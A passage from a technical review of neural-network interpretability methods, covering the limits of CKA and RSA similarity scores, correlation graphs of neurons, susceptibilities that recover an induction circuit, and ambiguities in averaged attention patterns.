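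This loss differs in kind from those in crystallography. The theorem covers every score that uses only the activations, even one that uses them in full. These scores lack the correct answers, which third-order statistics of the activations would not supply.

Sweeney also tested the idea on Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight language model. Every version of the task used the same questions, ending with "The answer is", but a different pair of answer words, such as Yes/No or True/False. The model reads from left to right, so its activations just before the answer were identical in every version. Yet training on one pair helped much more with some pairs than with others. Activation similarity identified the best pair to train on 20% of the time, the same as guessing. Sweeney's estimate of update similarity did so 66.7% of the time, and a simpler estimate based on errors alone did so 72.2% of the time.

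Activation similarity did much better when the inputs differed. In a test with 100 kinds of text and 24 candidate sources for each, it picked the best source 46.3% of the time, compared with 45.7% for Sweeney's method. Sweeney does not claim that CKA is uninformative in general. The theorem applies only to the output layer and to tasks that share a set of possible answers. It also concerns what a network would learn next, and two tasks that share all their activations may well share the mechanism that produces them.

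### Same function, different scores

Low scores can also mislead. Davari and colleagues examined this kind of problem in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (2022). Bertram and colleagues cite it as one of several papers that propose comparing systems' outputs.

The rescaling symmetry of ReLU networks gives a simple example. In the small network with activations (3, 3), (3, 0) and (0, 3), we can double everything coming into unit 1 and halve its outgoing weights. The function stays the same, but the activations become (6, 3), (6, 0) and (0, 3), and the CKA between the two versions is 0.91. With a factor of ten instead of two, the CKA is 0.80.

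Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how far such changes can go in a two-layer linear network, which computes

ŷ = W₂W₁x

with no nonlinear function between the layers. For any invertible matrix Q, we can replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹. The two changes cancel in the output. The inner product between the hidden activations for inputs x and x′, however, goes from xᵀW₁ᵀW₁x′ to xᵀW₁ᵀQᵀQW₁x′. A rotation satisfies QᵀQ = I and makes no difference, but stretching or shearing the hidden layer generally changes the Gram matrix.

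The hidden activations can therefore vary a lot. Braun and colleagues arranged the hidden activations for a set of items in the shape of an elephant without changing the outputs. In a ReLU network trained on handwritten digits, they changed the activations on 1,024 images to form a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted class of any training image. Conversely, changing only W₂ gives a different function with exactly the same hidden activations.

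Some solutions leave no such freedom. Let USVᵀ be the singular value decomposition of the best linear function for the task (the smallest one, if there are several). If the squared weights of the whole network add up to as little as possible, then

W₁ = R√S Vᵀ and W₂ = U√S Rᵀ,

where R is a rotation. The inner product between hidden activations is then xᵀVSVᵀx′, which does not contain R. So the task determines the whole Gram matrix, but it still does not determine what any individual unit does.

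Braun and colleagues found that robustness to random errors in the weights pushes a network towards a solution with a unique Gram matrix, while good performance on new data and robustness to input noise do not. An error in W₂ raises the loss more when the hidden activations are large, and an error in W₁ raises it more when the weights in W₂ are large. With suitably scaled weight noise, the expected loss therefore grows with ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖², where X has one column per input, and all solutions that minimise this sum have the same Gram matrix. Training methods that keep the weights small could have a similar effect.

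Theiss and colleagues extended these results to nonlinear networks with one hidden layer. They fixed the function a ReLU network computes and studied the range of RSA scores it could have with a reference, such as a brain recording. This range widens as the network gets more units, until it reaches a limit that is the same for every function. When each input contains at least as many numbers as there are test inputs, as is common with images, the limit is usually the whole range from −1 to 1. For 50 test inputs, 1,224 units beyond the minimum are enough to reach the limit. Under certain conditions, choosing the smallest weights makes the Gram matrix unique again, as in the linear case. Each unit's response pattern then counts in proportion to its contribution to the function.

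Those networks were altered on purpose, but independently trained networks can also have low scores while being equally useful. Shkolnikov (2026) used linear probes to predict finger joint angles from the activations of image models. Five models gave statistically equivalent accuracy, although the CKA between two of them, SigLIP 2 and CLIP, was only 0.41. Across all 28 pairs of eight models, CKA was unrelated to the difference in accuracy. This is weaker evidence than the exact constructions because two networks can be equally accurate on one task and still compute different functions. Shkolnikov also notes that the probes predict only five numbers from about a thousand activations, so very different sets of activations could give the same accuracy.

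### Why a nonlinearity can reveal the units

Rotating a layer's activations doesn't change that layer's Gram matrix, but the rotation may be detectable in the next layer. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) uses this to prove that networks that agree only loosely can be forced to agree unit by unit. The name comes from Cao and Yamins's (2024) principle that harder tasks can be solved in fewer ways, so their solutions should be more similar.

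The theorem concerns the units' totals, z, before the nonlinear function acts on them. Two networks agree affinely at a layer if a linear map plus a constant turns network A's totals into network B's for every input, and never turns different totals into the same ones. This agreement is loose, because the map can rotate, stretch and mix units. The theorem is that if two networks agree affinely at two adjacent layers, every unit that the task uses in the earlier layer of A is a constant multiple of some unit in B.

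Suppose A has two units with totals z₁ and z₂, while the corresponding totals in B are z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂. The networks agree affinely at this layer. Their totals differ only by a rotation, a reflection and a change of scale, so RSA and CKA on the totals are both 1.

After ReLU, with z₂ fixed at 1 and z₁ increasing from −3 to 3, the activations in A are ReLU(z₁) and 1, so their graph bends only at z₁ = 0. The activations in B are ReLU(z₁ + 1) and ReLU(z₁ − 1), which bend at −1 and 1. The next layer takes weighted sums of these activations. An affine map can stretch or tilt the resulting graphs, but it cannot move a bend to a different input. If both networks use these units, no affine map can relate their next layers.

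The general proof follows the same reasoning. Each ReLU unit creates a bend along the surface where its total is zero. If the networks agree affinely at the next layer, the bends must occur in the same places, so each used unit in A has the same surface as some unit in B. Two affine functions that are zero in the same places are multiples of each other, so the units match.

A unit counts as used if some inputs put its total above zero and others below, its outgoing weights are not all zero, and it has a bend that no other unit shares. If a task needs at least m used units in a layer of d units, at least m/d of the units must match. For example, if a task needs 600 of the 1,000 units in a layer, at least 60% match. Yamins and Nayebi also prove an approximate version: if the errors in the affine agreement are small, only a limited number of units can be badly matched. They prove similar results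 for softplus, a smooth relative of ReLU, using curvature in place of bends.

A second theorem requires checking only the last layer instead of two. If two networks are minimal, meaning roughly that no layer contains redundant units, and their last layers agree up to an affine map, then their units match in every earlier layer too. Like the theorem about point sets, this result is generic, so it allows rare exceptions. Yamins and Nayebi see no immediate reason why training should produce these exceptions, but they leave the question open.

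### What this means for RSA and CKA

Yamins and Nayebi prove that when CKA is close to 1, a rotation and a change of scale nearly turn one network's centred activations into the other's, which is a form of affine agreement. So near-perfect CKA on the totals of two adjacent layers can support a conclusion about individual units that neither layer's score supports alone. The extra information comes from the known shape of the nonlinear function and the requirement that the units are used.

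The reverse does not hold, because networks whose units match perfectly can still have low scores. Suppose two units have uncorrelated responses of equal variance. Network A contains M copies of the first unit and one of the second, and network B contains one copy of the first and M of the second. If each set of copies shares the original unit's outgoing weights equally, both networks compute the same function, but their CKA is

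2M/(M² + 1).

With ten copies this is about 0.2, and it approaches zero as M grows. RSA has the same weakness.

Yamins and Nayebi suggest correcting the scores by counting each distinct unit once and giving all units the same size. Affine agreement at two adjacent layers, together with minimality, then guarantees a perfect score. But the correction requires the responses of individual units, which a Gram matrix doesn't contain, so the corrected score can't be computed from Gram matrices alone.

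A perfect match between two networks would show that they work in the same way, but researchers would still have to find out how. They have disagreed about the mechanism even in small networks trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face).

### Whether large models meet the assumptions

Duplicate and unused units violate the theorems' assumptions, and large models can contain many of both. Theiss and colleagues argue that if networks grow along with their tasks, harder tasks won't necessarily narrow the range of solutions unless something else, such as a preference for small weights, removes the redundancy.

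Yamins and Nayebi reply, in effect, that redundancy should be measured by the fraction of a layer's units that the task requires, not by the number of parameters. They expect this fraction to be moderate or high in trained models. One reason they give is that language models continue to improve as their size, training data and computing power increase together, which suggests that the added capacity is useful.

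Yamins and Nayebi have not measured the fraction, however, and the argument from scale is indirect. A larger model can improve because some of its additional units are useful, even if many others are redundant. They propose estimating the fraction by removing units from trained networks or retraining the networks with narrower layers. The approximate theorems also contain constants that Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated for any real architecture, so it is unclear how high a score must be to guarantee anything about the units.

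In transformers, the theorems apply only to some components. Yamins and Nayebi find that units inside the MLPs can be forced to match, and that a similar result holds for attention heads but not for individual coordinates of the residual stream. Affine agreement can still spread from layer to layer through the residual stream, but its coordinates don't pass one at a time through a nonlinearity whose bends would single out particular axes.

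## Correlation graphs of neurons and susceptibilities of components

A Gram matrix does not record what individual units do, so researchers who want to map a network's parts often go back to correlations between units. They draw each unit as a point and link two points when the units' activity is correlated. Neuroscientists call such a map *functional connectivity*. They use a different kind of scan to trace structural connectivity, the nerve fibres that physically link brain regions. In an artificial network, the weights take the place of the fibres, and analysts can read them to check how well the two maps agree.

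### Predicting performance from correlations

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, introduced a method called graph probing, which has three steps:

1. Run a language model on a text of 256 to 1,024 tokens and record one layer's hidden state at every token.
2. For every pair of coordinates in the hidden state, which Zheng and colleagues call neurons, compute the Pearson correlation across the tokens. This is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, so it lies between −1 and 1.
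3. Give the whole table of correlations to a probe, and train the probe to predict the model's perplexity on that text.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 20 means the model does as well, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

Zheng and colleagues used about 10,000 texts per model and kept a fifth for testing. The following table gives R², the share of the variation in perplexity that each probe explained on the test texts. "MLP" in the table means a probe with one hidden layer.

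| Model | Activations, linear | Activations, MLP | Correlations, linear | Correlations, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.86 | 0.91 |

Zheng and colleagues discarded the weakest 90% of the correlations with little loss of predictive accuracy. When they kept only 1%, R² was still above 0.6. Sparse graphs also made it practical to study models with up to 14 billion parameters, where the best R² was over 0.91.

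Zheng and colleagues conclude that the correlations contain much richer information about performance than the activations do. This cannot be literally true, because the correlations are computed from the activations. The last layer's activations at every token, together with the output weights and the text, determine the perplexity exactly. An R² of 0.4 must therefore reflect how the baseline condenses the activations.

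Zheng and colleagues do not say how they did this for perplexity. In a similar test on dates and places, they label the baseline "average activation", and in a test on false answers they use the activations at the last token. Either choice would reduce a text to 768 numbers in GPT-2, whereas the correlation table has 294,528 different entries. The gap between activations and correlations was smaller for dates and places. With GPT-2, the better activation probe reached 0.34 for the dates of artworks, compared with 0.54 for correlations, and 0.57 for the locations of places, compared with 0.65.

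The result shows that pairwise statistics keep useful information that a simple condensed version loses. It shows less clearly that the pairs themselves are needed. Each neuron's variance might explain much of the result, and so might the length of the text, since later tokens have more context and are often easier to predict.

### Hub neurons

Zheng and colleagues also looked for hubs, the neurons with the strongest overall correlations with the rest. They averaged the graphs over all texts for two Qwen2.5 models and listed the top 50 hubs. Nearly 40 of these were hubs in every text.

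They then set 1% of the neurons in a middle layer to zero and tested five Qwen2.5 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Removing random neurons lowered accuracy by less than 1%, while removing the neurons with the highest activations lowered it by at least 20%. Removing hubs lowered it the most, with drops ranging from 45.4% in the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) to 69.8% in the largest (14 billion).

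This is causal evidence that hub neurons are important, and that correlations are a good way to find them. Zheng and colleagues also conclude that the models use their correlation structure to compute. The experiment does not establish this, because setting a neuron to zero removes its activations as well as its correlations. Later layers receive the activations, whereas a correlation is a summary over a whole text. Zero may also be far from a hub's usual value, so some of the damage may come from giving later layers inputs they never normally receive.

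### Why the graph is not a wiring diagram

All 10,384 of GPT-2's graphs came from the same weights, so the differences between them that the probe uses to predict perplexity cannot be differences in wiring. The links in a one-layer graph are not direct connections either, since neurons in the same layer do not act on each other. *Structural Graph Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2026), which applies the method to models that process images and text, describes its graphs as a view of correlations "rather than a literal wiring diagram".

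Another experiment by Zheng and colleagues suggests that much of the graph comes from the text. They trained a pair of encoders to match GPT-2 graphs with Pythia graphs that came from the same text. The encoders scored 92 on a scale where guessing gives 50 and perfect matching gives 100, even though the two models have different weights and training data.

Neuroscientists usually cannot observe a circuit's wiring directly, so they have long tried to infer it from activity. Das and Fiete (2020), in *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks*, studied circuits whose neurons feed back on one another. They found that even sophisticated methods, with unlimited data from every cell, tend to infer connections between neurons that are highly correlated but unconnected. The errors arise when the statistical model used for inference differs from the circuit's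 true dynamics, a mismatch they consider inevitable in practice.

A common input is enough to produce this kind of error, even without feedback. Suppose a unit z is −6, 0 or 6 with equal probability. Two later units, a and b, are not connected to each other, and each computes ReLU(z) plus a term with variance 2. The two added terms are independent of z and of each other. ReLU(z) is 0 with probability 2/3 and 6 with probability 1/3, so its variance is 8. Therefore a and b each have variance 10, and their covariance is 8, which gives a correlation of 0.8.

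An analyst who has also recorded z can try to subtract its influence. The best linear prediction of ReLU(z) from z is 2 + z/2, which equals −1, 2 or 5. Subtracting this prediction from a and b leaves the same remainder in both, equal to 1, −2 or 1, with variance 2. After the subtraction, each unit has variance 4 and their covariance is 2, so a correlation of 0.5 remains. More data will not reduce it, because the error comes from fitting a straight line to a ReLU. If a and b responded to z linearly, the same subtraction would leave no correlation.

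Errors of this kind seem to get worse as neurons influence each other more. *Resolving non-identifiability mitigates systematic errors in simultaneous models of neural tuning* reports that stronger coupling makes the estimates less accurate when unrecorded activity is correlated over time.

Das and Fiete suggest that a simple suppressive input that pushes the circuit far from its usual activity might reduce the bias. Medical Xpress' *Study reveals that methods to infer the connectivity of neural circuits* (2020) quotes them as saying that simple correlations from such data could give much better estimates than sophisticated methods applied to ordinary activity. In the example, holding z at −6 would remove the shared part of a and b, so their correlation would vanish.

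### Comparing correlations with weights

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Transformer Connectomics*, compared the structural and functional connectivity of attention heads, a comparison that is very difficult to make in brains. To measure structural connectivity, they multiply the matrix through which an earlier head writes to the residual stream by the matrices through which a later head reads from it. The size of the product shows how strongly the first head could influence the second. To measure functional connectivity, they correlate the sizes of the heads' outputs across tokens, after subtracting the part predictable from the size of the residual stream, which all heads share.

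The two measures were almost uncorrelated across all pairs of heads in different layers, with correlations of 0.075 in Llama-3.1-8B, −0.03 in GPT-2 Small and 0.00 in Pythia-160M. The correlation was higher at some depths. In Pythia-160M it was 0.40 in the earliest third of the layers and −0.07 in the last third, while in GPT-2 Small it was 0.20 in both the middle and the last third.

The poor agreement may have causes other than functional connectivity. The structural measure gives the capacity of a path, which the network may never use on real text. Li and colleagues also leave out the MLPs, through which one head can affect another indirectly.

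Correlations did reveal other facts about the networks. In Llama-3.1-8B, groups of four heads share the weights that compute their keys and values. Heads in the same group were about twice as strongly correlated as other heads in their layer (0.36 versus 0.18 on average). These heads do not feed into each other, so the correlation reflects their shared weights rather than a connection between them.

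Li and colleagues also tested the method on a known circuit in GPT-2 Small, whose 26 heads identify the indirect object of a sentence. Earlier researchers had used interventions to assign these heads to seven roles. Li and colleagues grouped all 144 heads by their correlations on ordinary text and measured how well the groups matched the roles, on a scale from 0 to 1. The match scored between 0.37 and 0.41, compared with about 0.17 when they shuffled the roles and 0.05 in a network with random weights. Heads with the same role therefore tend to be active together, but the grouping recovers the roles only partly and does not show what any role is.

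*Looking Inside LLMs* (2026) condenses the graph further by keeping only the strongest similarities between heads and measuring how far the result is a "small world", with dense clusters and short paths between them. Some clustering is automatic in such graphs. If head A has a correlation of 0.9 with head B, and B has the same correlation with head C, then A and C must have a correlation of at least 0.62. Weights have no such constraint. A single index for the whole graph stays the same if the heads trade places, so it discards the labels, as a Patterson map does. It also discards most of the remaining detail.

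In *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) applied independent component analysis, which uses statistics beyond pairwise correlations to choose among rotations that a covariance matrix cannot distinguish. The groups of neurons it found often recurred across texts in GPT-2, but less often in larger models. Disabling certain groups with under 2% of the neurons seriously impaired performance. These groups are still patterns of joint activity, so they do not show how the neurons influence each other.

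### Covariances over changes to the weights

Susceptibilities are also covariances, but they come from changing the network rather than observing it. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced them for neural networks in *Structural Inference*. The idea comes from physics, where magnetic susceptibility measures how strongly a material responds to a magnetic field.

The procedure starts with the trained weights w* and draws many slightly different sets of weights w at random, with probability proportional to

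exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²).

L(w) is the network's average loss on its training data, and the constants nβ and γ control the size of the changes. Changes that do a lot of damage, or that move far from w*, are rare. To study one component C, such as an attention head, Baker and colleagues let only the weights of C vary. For each sample they record φ, the rise in the overall loss, and ℓ, the loss on one particular token in one particular context. The susceptibility of C to that token is

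χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L).

(In their estimate, one of the averages inside the covariance comes from samples in which all the weights vary.)

Suppose three sampled changes to a head have these effects, in hundredths of a unit of loss:

| | Change 1 | Change 2 | Change 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall loss | +1 | +2 | +3 |
| Loss on token P | +2 | +4 | +6 |
| Loss on token Q | −1 | −2 | −3 |

For token P, ℓ − L rises by 1, 2 and 3, and its covariance with the overall loss is ⅔, so χ = −⅔. For token Q, ℓ − L changes by −2, −4 and −6, so χ = 4/3. Damaging the head makes P harder to predict and Q easier. Baker and colleagues would say that the head *expresses* P and *suppresses* Q. A token that the head doesn't affect has χ = ⅔, so they subtract each head's average χ over many tokens before interpreting the signs.

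The same number also describes a response to different training data. Suppose we shift a small fraction h of the data towards one token in its context. The loss then changes from L to L + h(ℓ − L), which multiplies the probability of each sample by about 1 − nβh(ℓ − L). Samples with a high loss on that token lose probability and the others gain it, as *Patterning in Practice* (2026) illustrates. The average of φ therefore changes by

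−nβh · Cov(φ, ℓ − L) = nβh · χ.

So a covariance measured on the original data predicts how the component would respond to a small change in the data.

### Recovering the induction circuit

Baker and colleagues collect the susceptibilities in a response matrix X, with a row for every token in its context and a column for every head. The singular value decomposition writes this matrix as a sum,

X = σ₁v₁u₁ᵀ + σ₂v₂u₂ᵀ + …

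Each v is a pattern over tokens, each u is a pattern over heads, and σ is the strength of the link between them. Baker and colleagues standardise the columns first, which makes this a principal component analysis. The patterns over heads then depend only on how pairs of columns vary together, so the method takes pairwise statistics twice, first over changes to the weights and then over tokens.

They tested it on a language model with 3 million parameters, two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLPs. Earlier research had found an induction circuit in this model, made up of three heads in the first layer and two in the second. Induction is the continuation of a repeated phrase. If "the cat" appeared earlier in a text and "the" appears again, an induction head finds the token that followed "the" the first time and raises the probability of "cat". It relies on heads in the first layer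 that record, at each position, which token came before.

The first principal component was nearly uniform across the heads. It mostly separated the beginnings of words from their ends, and explained 95.3% of the variance in the first layer and 99.1% in the second. The second component explained only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it was positive for the five heads in the induction circuit and negative for the other eleven. In the data, it separated repeated phrases from the ends of words. Three more models trained from different random starting points gave the same result.

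Some of this pattern was inevitable. Principal components are perpendicular, so if the first has the same sign for every head, the second must have both signs. But there are 127 ways to divide eight heads into two groups, and the method found the right one in both layers.

The third component was less clear. It picked out three heads that earlier experiments had linked to matching brackets, along with at least one whose role is uncertain.

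Even the clear result identifies which heads are in the circuit but not the steps the circuit carries out. The second component does not show that the first-layer heads pass information to the second-layer heads, or what they pass. Baker and colleagues could call it the induction circuit because earlier researchers had already worked out both.

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) plotted the same model's susceptibilities at several stages of training and noticed a group of spaces and line breaks separating from the other tokens. They attribute this group, which they call the "spacing fin", to a previously unknown structure that counts spaces.

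### Clusters of tokens in larger models

*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters. It computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context, linked each token to those with the most similar susceptibilities, and found 510 clusters with many links inside and few leading out.

Different tokens in the same cluster tend to have the same function. For example, "will", "must", "should" and "would" form one cluster when they follow a subject. The same token can also belong to different clusters, as an asterisk does when it stands for multiplication and when it marks italics. In most of 30 randomly sampled clusters, a single theme described more than 90% of the tokens.

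Gordon and colleagues compared the clusters with the features of sparse autoencoders, models that rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. About half the clusters (259 of 510) had a matching feature. The autoencoders were trained on activations from Pythia-70M, a larger model. The two methods therefore agree on patterns that both models respond to, but the comparison gives little evidence about the internal workings of either model.

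The clusters also persisted when Gordon and colleagues recomputed the susceptibilities in models with 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters. A search for new clusters in these larger models found fewer, between 241 and 358. Gordon and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including noisier sampling and the larger number of patterns these models respond to.

Their theory explains why the clusters might persist. It describes the training data as a mixture of patterns and each susceptibility as a sum of the model's responses to those patterns. Two tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons will have similar susceptibilities in any model. The clusters are therefore good evidence of what a model responds to, but models with different mechanisms could have the same clusters.

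### What the response adds

In the common-input example, a and b have a correlation of 0.8, but changing the weights of a would not affect b. Susceptibilities use information about the effects of changing weights. When only one head's weights vary, any change in the loss must be an effect of that head. This information distinguishes a chain of influence from a fork with the same correlations, but it covers only a head's effect on the loss, not the path of that effect through the network.

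The prediction about training data is harder to justify, because it concerns an idealised distribution of weights rather than the training process that produced the model. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) calls the link between the two a hypothesis and tests it by retraining the 3-million-parameter model. Giving more weight to the tokens that the second principal component associates with induction made the circuit form sooner, and giving them less weight delayed or prevented its formation.

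In another experiment, Wang and Murfet trained transformers to recognise correctly nested brackets. Some learned to check the nesting, while others only checked for equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Both algorithms were perfect on the training data, although they disagree on sequences such as ")(". For each solution, Wang and Murfet measured how the training examples affect the *local learning coefficient*, which describes how tightly the loss constrains the weights around that solution. Some examples affected the coefficient very differently for the two solutions, and using these differences to change the training data changed the proportion of models that learned each algorithm.

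So responses can separate two algorithms whose outputs agree on all the training data. This is a stronger result than finding the members of a circuit. But the algorithms give different answers on other inputs, so the experiment does not show that responses can separate two mechanisms with the same input-output function.

Truong (2026) notes in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* that research on susceptibilities has not compared the response with the natural variation between repeated continuations of training, and makes this comparison for a different response. At many points in the training of small transformers, Truong tripled the weight decay (a pressure towards small weights) for 200 steps and repeated each run three times with different random batches. The effect on the loss after 500 steps was highly reproducible (reliability 0.93).

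Predicting that effect from the network's internal state was harder. Fifteen measurements of the weights, activations and gradients helped predict it within a training run. They also seemed to help find networks from other runs that would respond alike, improving the matches by 16.1%, but scrambled measurements did at least as well in 30% of control tests. A probe can therefore extract information from a set of measurements even when networks with similar measurements do not behave similarly.

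### What susceptibilities could still miss

The following ambiguities are deductions from the definition of a susceptibility, not experimental findings.

Suppose either of two heads can do the same job alone. If a and b measure the damage to each head, the loss might rise by a²b², which is zero unless both heads are damaged. Varying one head while the other is intact then never changes the loss, so both heads have zero susceptibility to every token, as they would if neither did anything. Neuroscientists had a similar problem when they silenced one hemisphere in mice and the animals' motor activity recovered. Such backups are plausible in language models, since Baker and colleagues cite research in which later layers compensate for the removal of earlier components.

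A covariance can also be zero when one quantity depends on the other, as with x and |x|. Near a minimum of the loss, changing one of a head's weights in either direction raises the overall loss, but it can raise the loss on one token in one direction and lower it in the other. If the weight changes by −2, −1, 1 and 2, the overall loss might rise by 4, 1, 1 and 4 while the loss on the token changes by −2, −1, 1 and 2. The lists of loss changes have zero covariance, so the token has the same susceptibility as one that the head does not affect. Real samples are unlikely to be perfectly symmetrical, so the measured effect would probably be smaller but not zero.

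Rescaling causes the opposite problem. Enlarging a head's value weights and shrinking its output weights by the same factor leaves its computation unchanged, but the term that keeps the samples close to w* measures distance in the weights themselves. The same head can therefore have different susceptibilities before and after the rescaling.

Wang and Murfet also point out that, mathematically, no small shift in the chosen data can produce a change in the components that is perpendicular to every u in the decomposition. Two networks could have the same response matrix while their heads are connected differently, because no entry in the matrix represents a connection between heads.

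Susceptibilities keep their labels, so none of these cases is strictly homometric. The backup heads are more like the XOR example, because the missing information is about a combination of parts rather than any single part.

Varying two heads at once would reveal the backup, but testing every pair would be expensive. Baker and colleagues spent around $5,000 to measure all 384 attention heads in Pythia-1.4B at one stage of training. The model has 73,536 pairs of heads, which would cost nearly a million dollars to test at the same price per measurement.

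## What averaged attention patterns leave out

Attention patterns take much less computation to collect than susceptibilities, because a transformer computes them every time it processes a text. They are also closer to a wiring diagram than correlations are, since a head uses them to weight the information it takes from each position. But each pattern covers only one text, and even GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, so researchers usually average the patterns or reduce them to a few numbers.

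### From scores to output

A head's attention weights come from comparing queries with keys. The score for position i reading from position j is sᵢⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ/√d, where d is the length of the query, and the softmax function turns the scores into attention weights:

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(sᵢₗ).

Before the mixture of values enters the residual stream, the head multiplies it by an output matrix.

Suppose the scores for three positions are 0, 0 and 0.69. Their exponentials are about 1, 1 and 2, so the attention weights are ¼, ¼ and ½. If the values are the single numbers 4, 0 and 2, the mixture is 1 + 0 + 1 = 2.

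The queries and keys determine where a head reads from, while the value and output matrices determine what it moves. Two heads with the same attention pattern can therefore have different effects. A head can also attend strongly to positions whose values are close to zero, in which case it adds almost nothing. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) compared 12 ways to detect such heads and found that the average size of a head's output worked best. Earlier criteria, which used only the attention weights, would miss 7% of heads that are inactive.

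Attention weights are pairwise in a looser sense than covariances. Each weight describes a pair of positions and is computed from the product of a query and a key, but the softmax makes it depend on the scores of all the other positions too.

### Common summaries

Four summaries are common:

- The *mean pattern* averages each aᵢⱼ over many texts.
- The *distance profile* gives the average attention weight at each distance, such as one token back or two tokens back.
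- The *entropy*, −Σⱼ aᵢⱼ log aᵢⱼ, is zero when all the attention goes to one position and highest when the head spreads it evenly. Researchers often divide it by its maximum, so that it lies between 0 and 1.
- The *similarity between heads* compares two patterns on the same text, for example by adding up the squared differences between their entries.

Researchers also use these summaries to make predictions. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026), for instance, computes a version of the entropy for every head in a language model to predict whether the model's answer is correct.

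### Same distances, different routes

In the text "a 1 b 2 c 3 d 4", the letters are at the odd positions and the digits are at the even ones. Head P attends one token back at even positions and two back at odd positions. Head Q does the reverse.

| Position | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P reads from | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Q reads from | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

Heads P and Q each attend one token back at three of these positions and two back at the other three, so their distance profiles are identical. Both have zero entropy, but P attends only to letters and Q only to digits.

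The mean pattern still separates the two heads if every text begins with a letter. But if half the texts begin with a digit, and P always reads the most recent earlier letter and Q the most recent earlier digit, the heads swap patterns in those texts. Averaged over all the texts, each head then divides its attention equally between one and two tokens back at every position, so the mean patterns are identical too. Each head's entropy is zero on every text, so its mean entropy is also zero, but the entropy of its mean pattern is log 2.

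Like a Patterson map, the distance profile adds up all the pairs with the same separation and discards which pairs they were. But P and Q are not strictly homometric. In a crystal, moving one atom changes its distances to all the others, so two different arrangements rarely have the same complete list of distances. A head can attend at a different distance from each position, so different patterns with the same profile are easy to find. Even for the six positions in the table, 20 patterns have three steps of one and three steps of two. An analyst can also remove this ambiguity by going back to the individual patterns.

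Averaging over mixed inputs causes problems in practice. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, studied transformers that process gene activity in single cells, with genes as tokens. Biologists hope to use the attention between genes to learn which genes regulate which. When Kendiukhov increased the number of cells from 200 to 1,000, the strongest links matched a database of known regulation less well in all nine runs, although a measure of the whole ranking improved. In a separate test on brain cells, grouping the cells by state before combining their scores improved recovery of known links by up to 1.85 times.

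### Different attention weights, same output

Even a complete attention pattern on a single text may not be the only one that produces the head's output. With the values 4, 0 and 2, the attention weights (¼, ¼, ½) give an output of 2, and so do (½, ½, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Any weights of the form (a, a, 1 − 2a), with a from 0 to ½, give the same output.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) showed in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that different attention patterns can give the same head output whenever a text is long enough. The head's output is AT, where A is the attention pattern and each row of the matrix T is one position's value multiplied by the output matrix. If each value has d_v numbers, T has at most d_v independent rows. To change one row of A without changing the output, we can adjust n numbers, one for each position, and must satisfy at most d_v independent conditions. The row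 can therefore move in at least n − d_v independent directions.

Requiring the new attention weights to sum to one adds another condition, so at least n − d_v − 1 directions remain. The weights also can't be negative, but softmax weights are always above zero, so a small enough change in any of these directions keeps them positive. The example has three positions and each value is a single number, which leaves 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 direction, the choice of a. In BERT, an early language model whose values have 64 numbers, a text of 128 tokens leaves at least 63 directions.

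Brunner and colleagues propose removing the part of the attention that T maps to zero, and call the result *effective attention*. In the example, this turns (¼, ¼, ½) into (0.4, 0, 0.2), which still gives 4 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.2 = 2. In BERT, effective attention is identical to ordinary attention for texts of fewer than 64 tokens, and the two become less correlated as texts get longer. In BERT's middle layers, ordinary attention peaks at a marker that separates sentences, but effective attention does not, so this peak has no influence on the output.

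Effective attention weights are no longer proportions (in the example, they sum to 0.6 rather than 1). *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) offers another correction that is also unique but keeps the weights as proportions.

A more basic objection is that a head may be unable to produce the alternative attention weights. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) therefore counts only alternatives that the head's own queries and keys could generate. For example, if the keys stay fixed and only one query changes, a BERT head has 64 numbers to adjust and 64 output numbers to preserve, so in general no small change to the query will preserve the output. Changing the matrices that compute the keys gives the head more freedom.

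Unlike the ambiguity in crystallography, this one does not come from missing data, since an analyst can read the actual attention weights. The argument undermines the inference that the head produced its output *because* it attended to particular positions.

### Nested brackets without a visible stack

Wen, Liu and colleagues worked out how much attention patterns can vary among transformers that solve the same task perfectly (*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, 2023). The task is to predict the next bracket in a correctly nested string such as [()], with several types of bracket and a limit on the depth of nesting. The textbook algorithm puts each opening bracket on a stack and removes it when its closing bracket arrives, so the bracket on top determines which closing bracket can come next. Earlier researchers had found attention heads whose pattern fit this algorithm,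 because they attended mostly to the last unmatched opening bracket.

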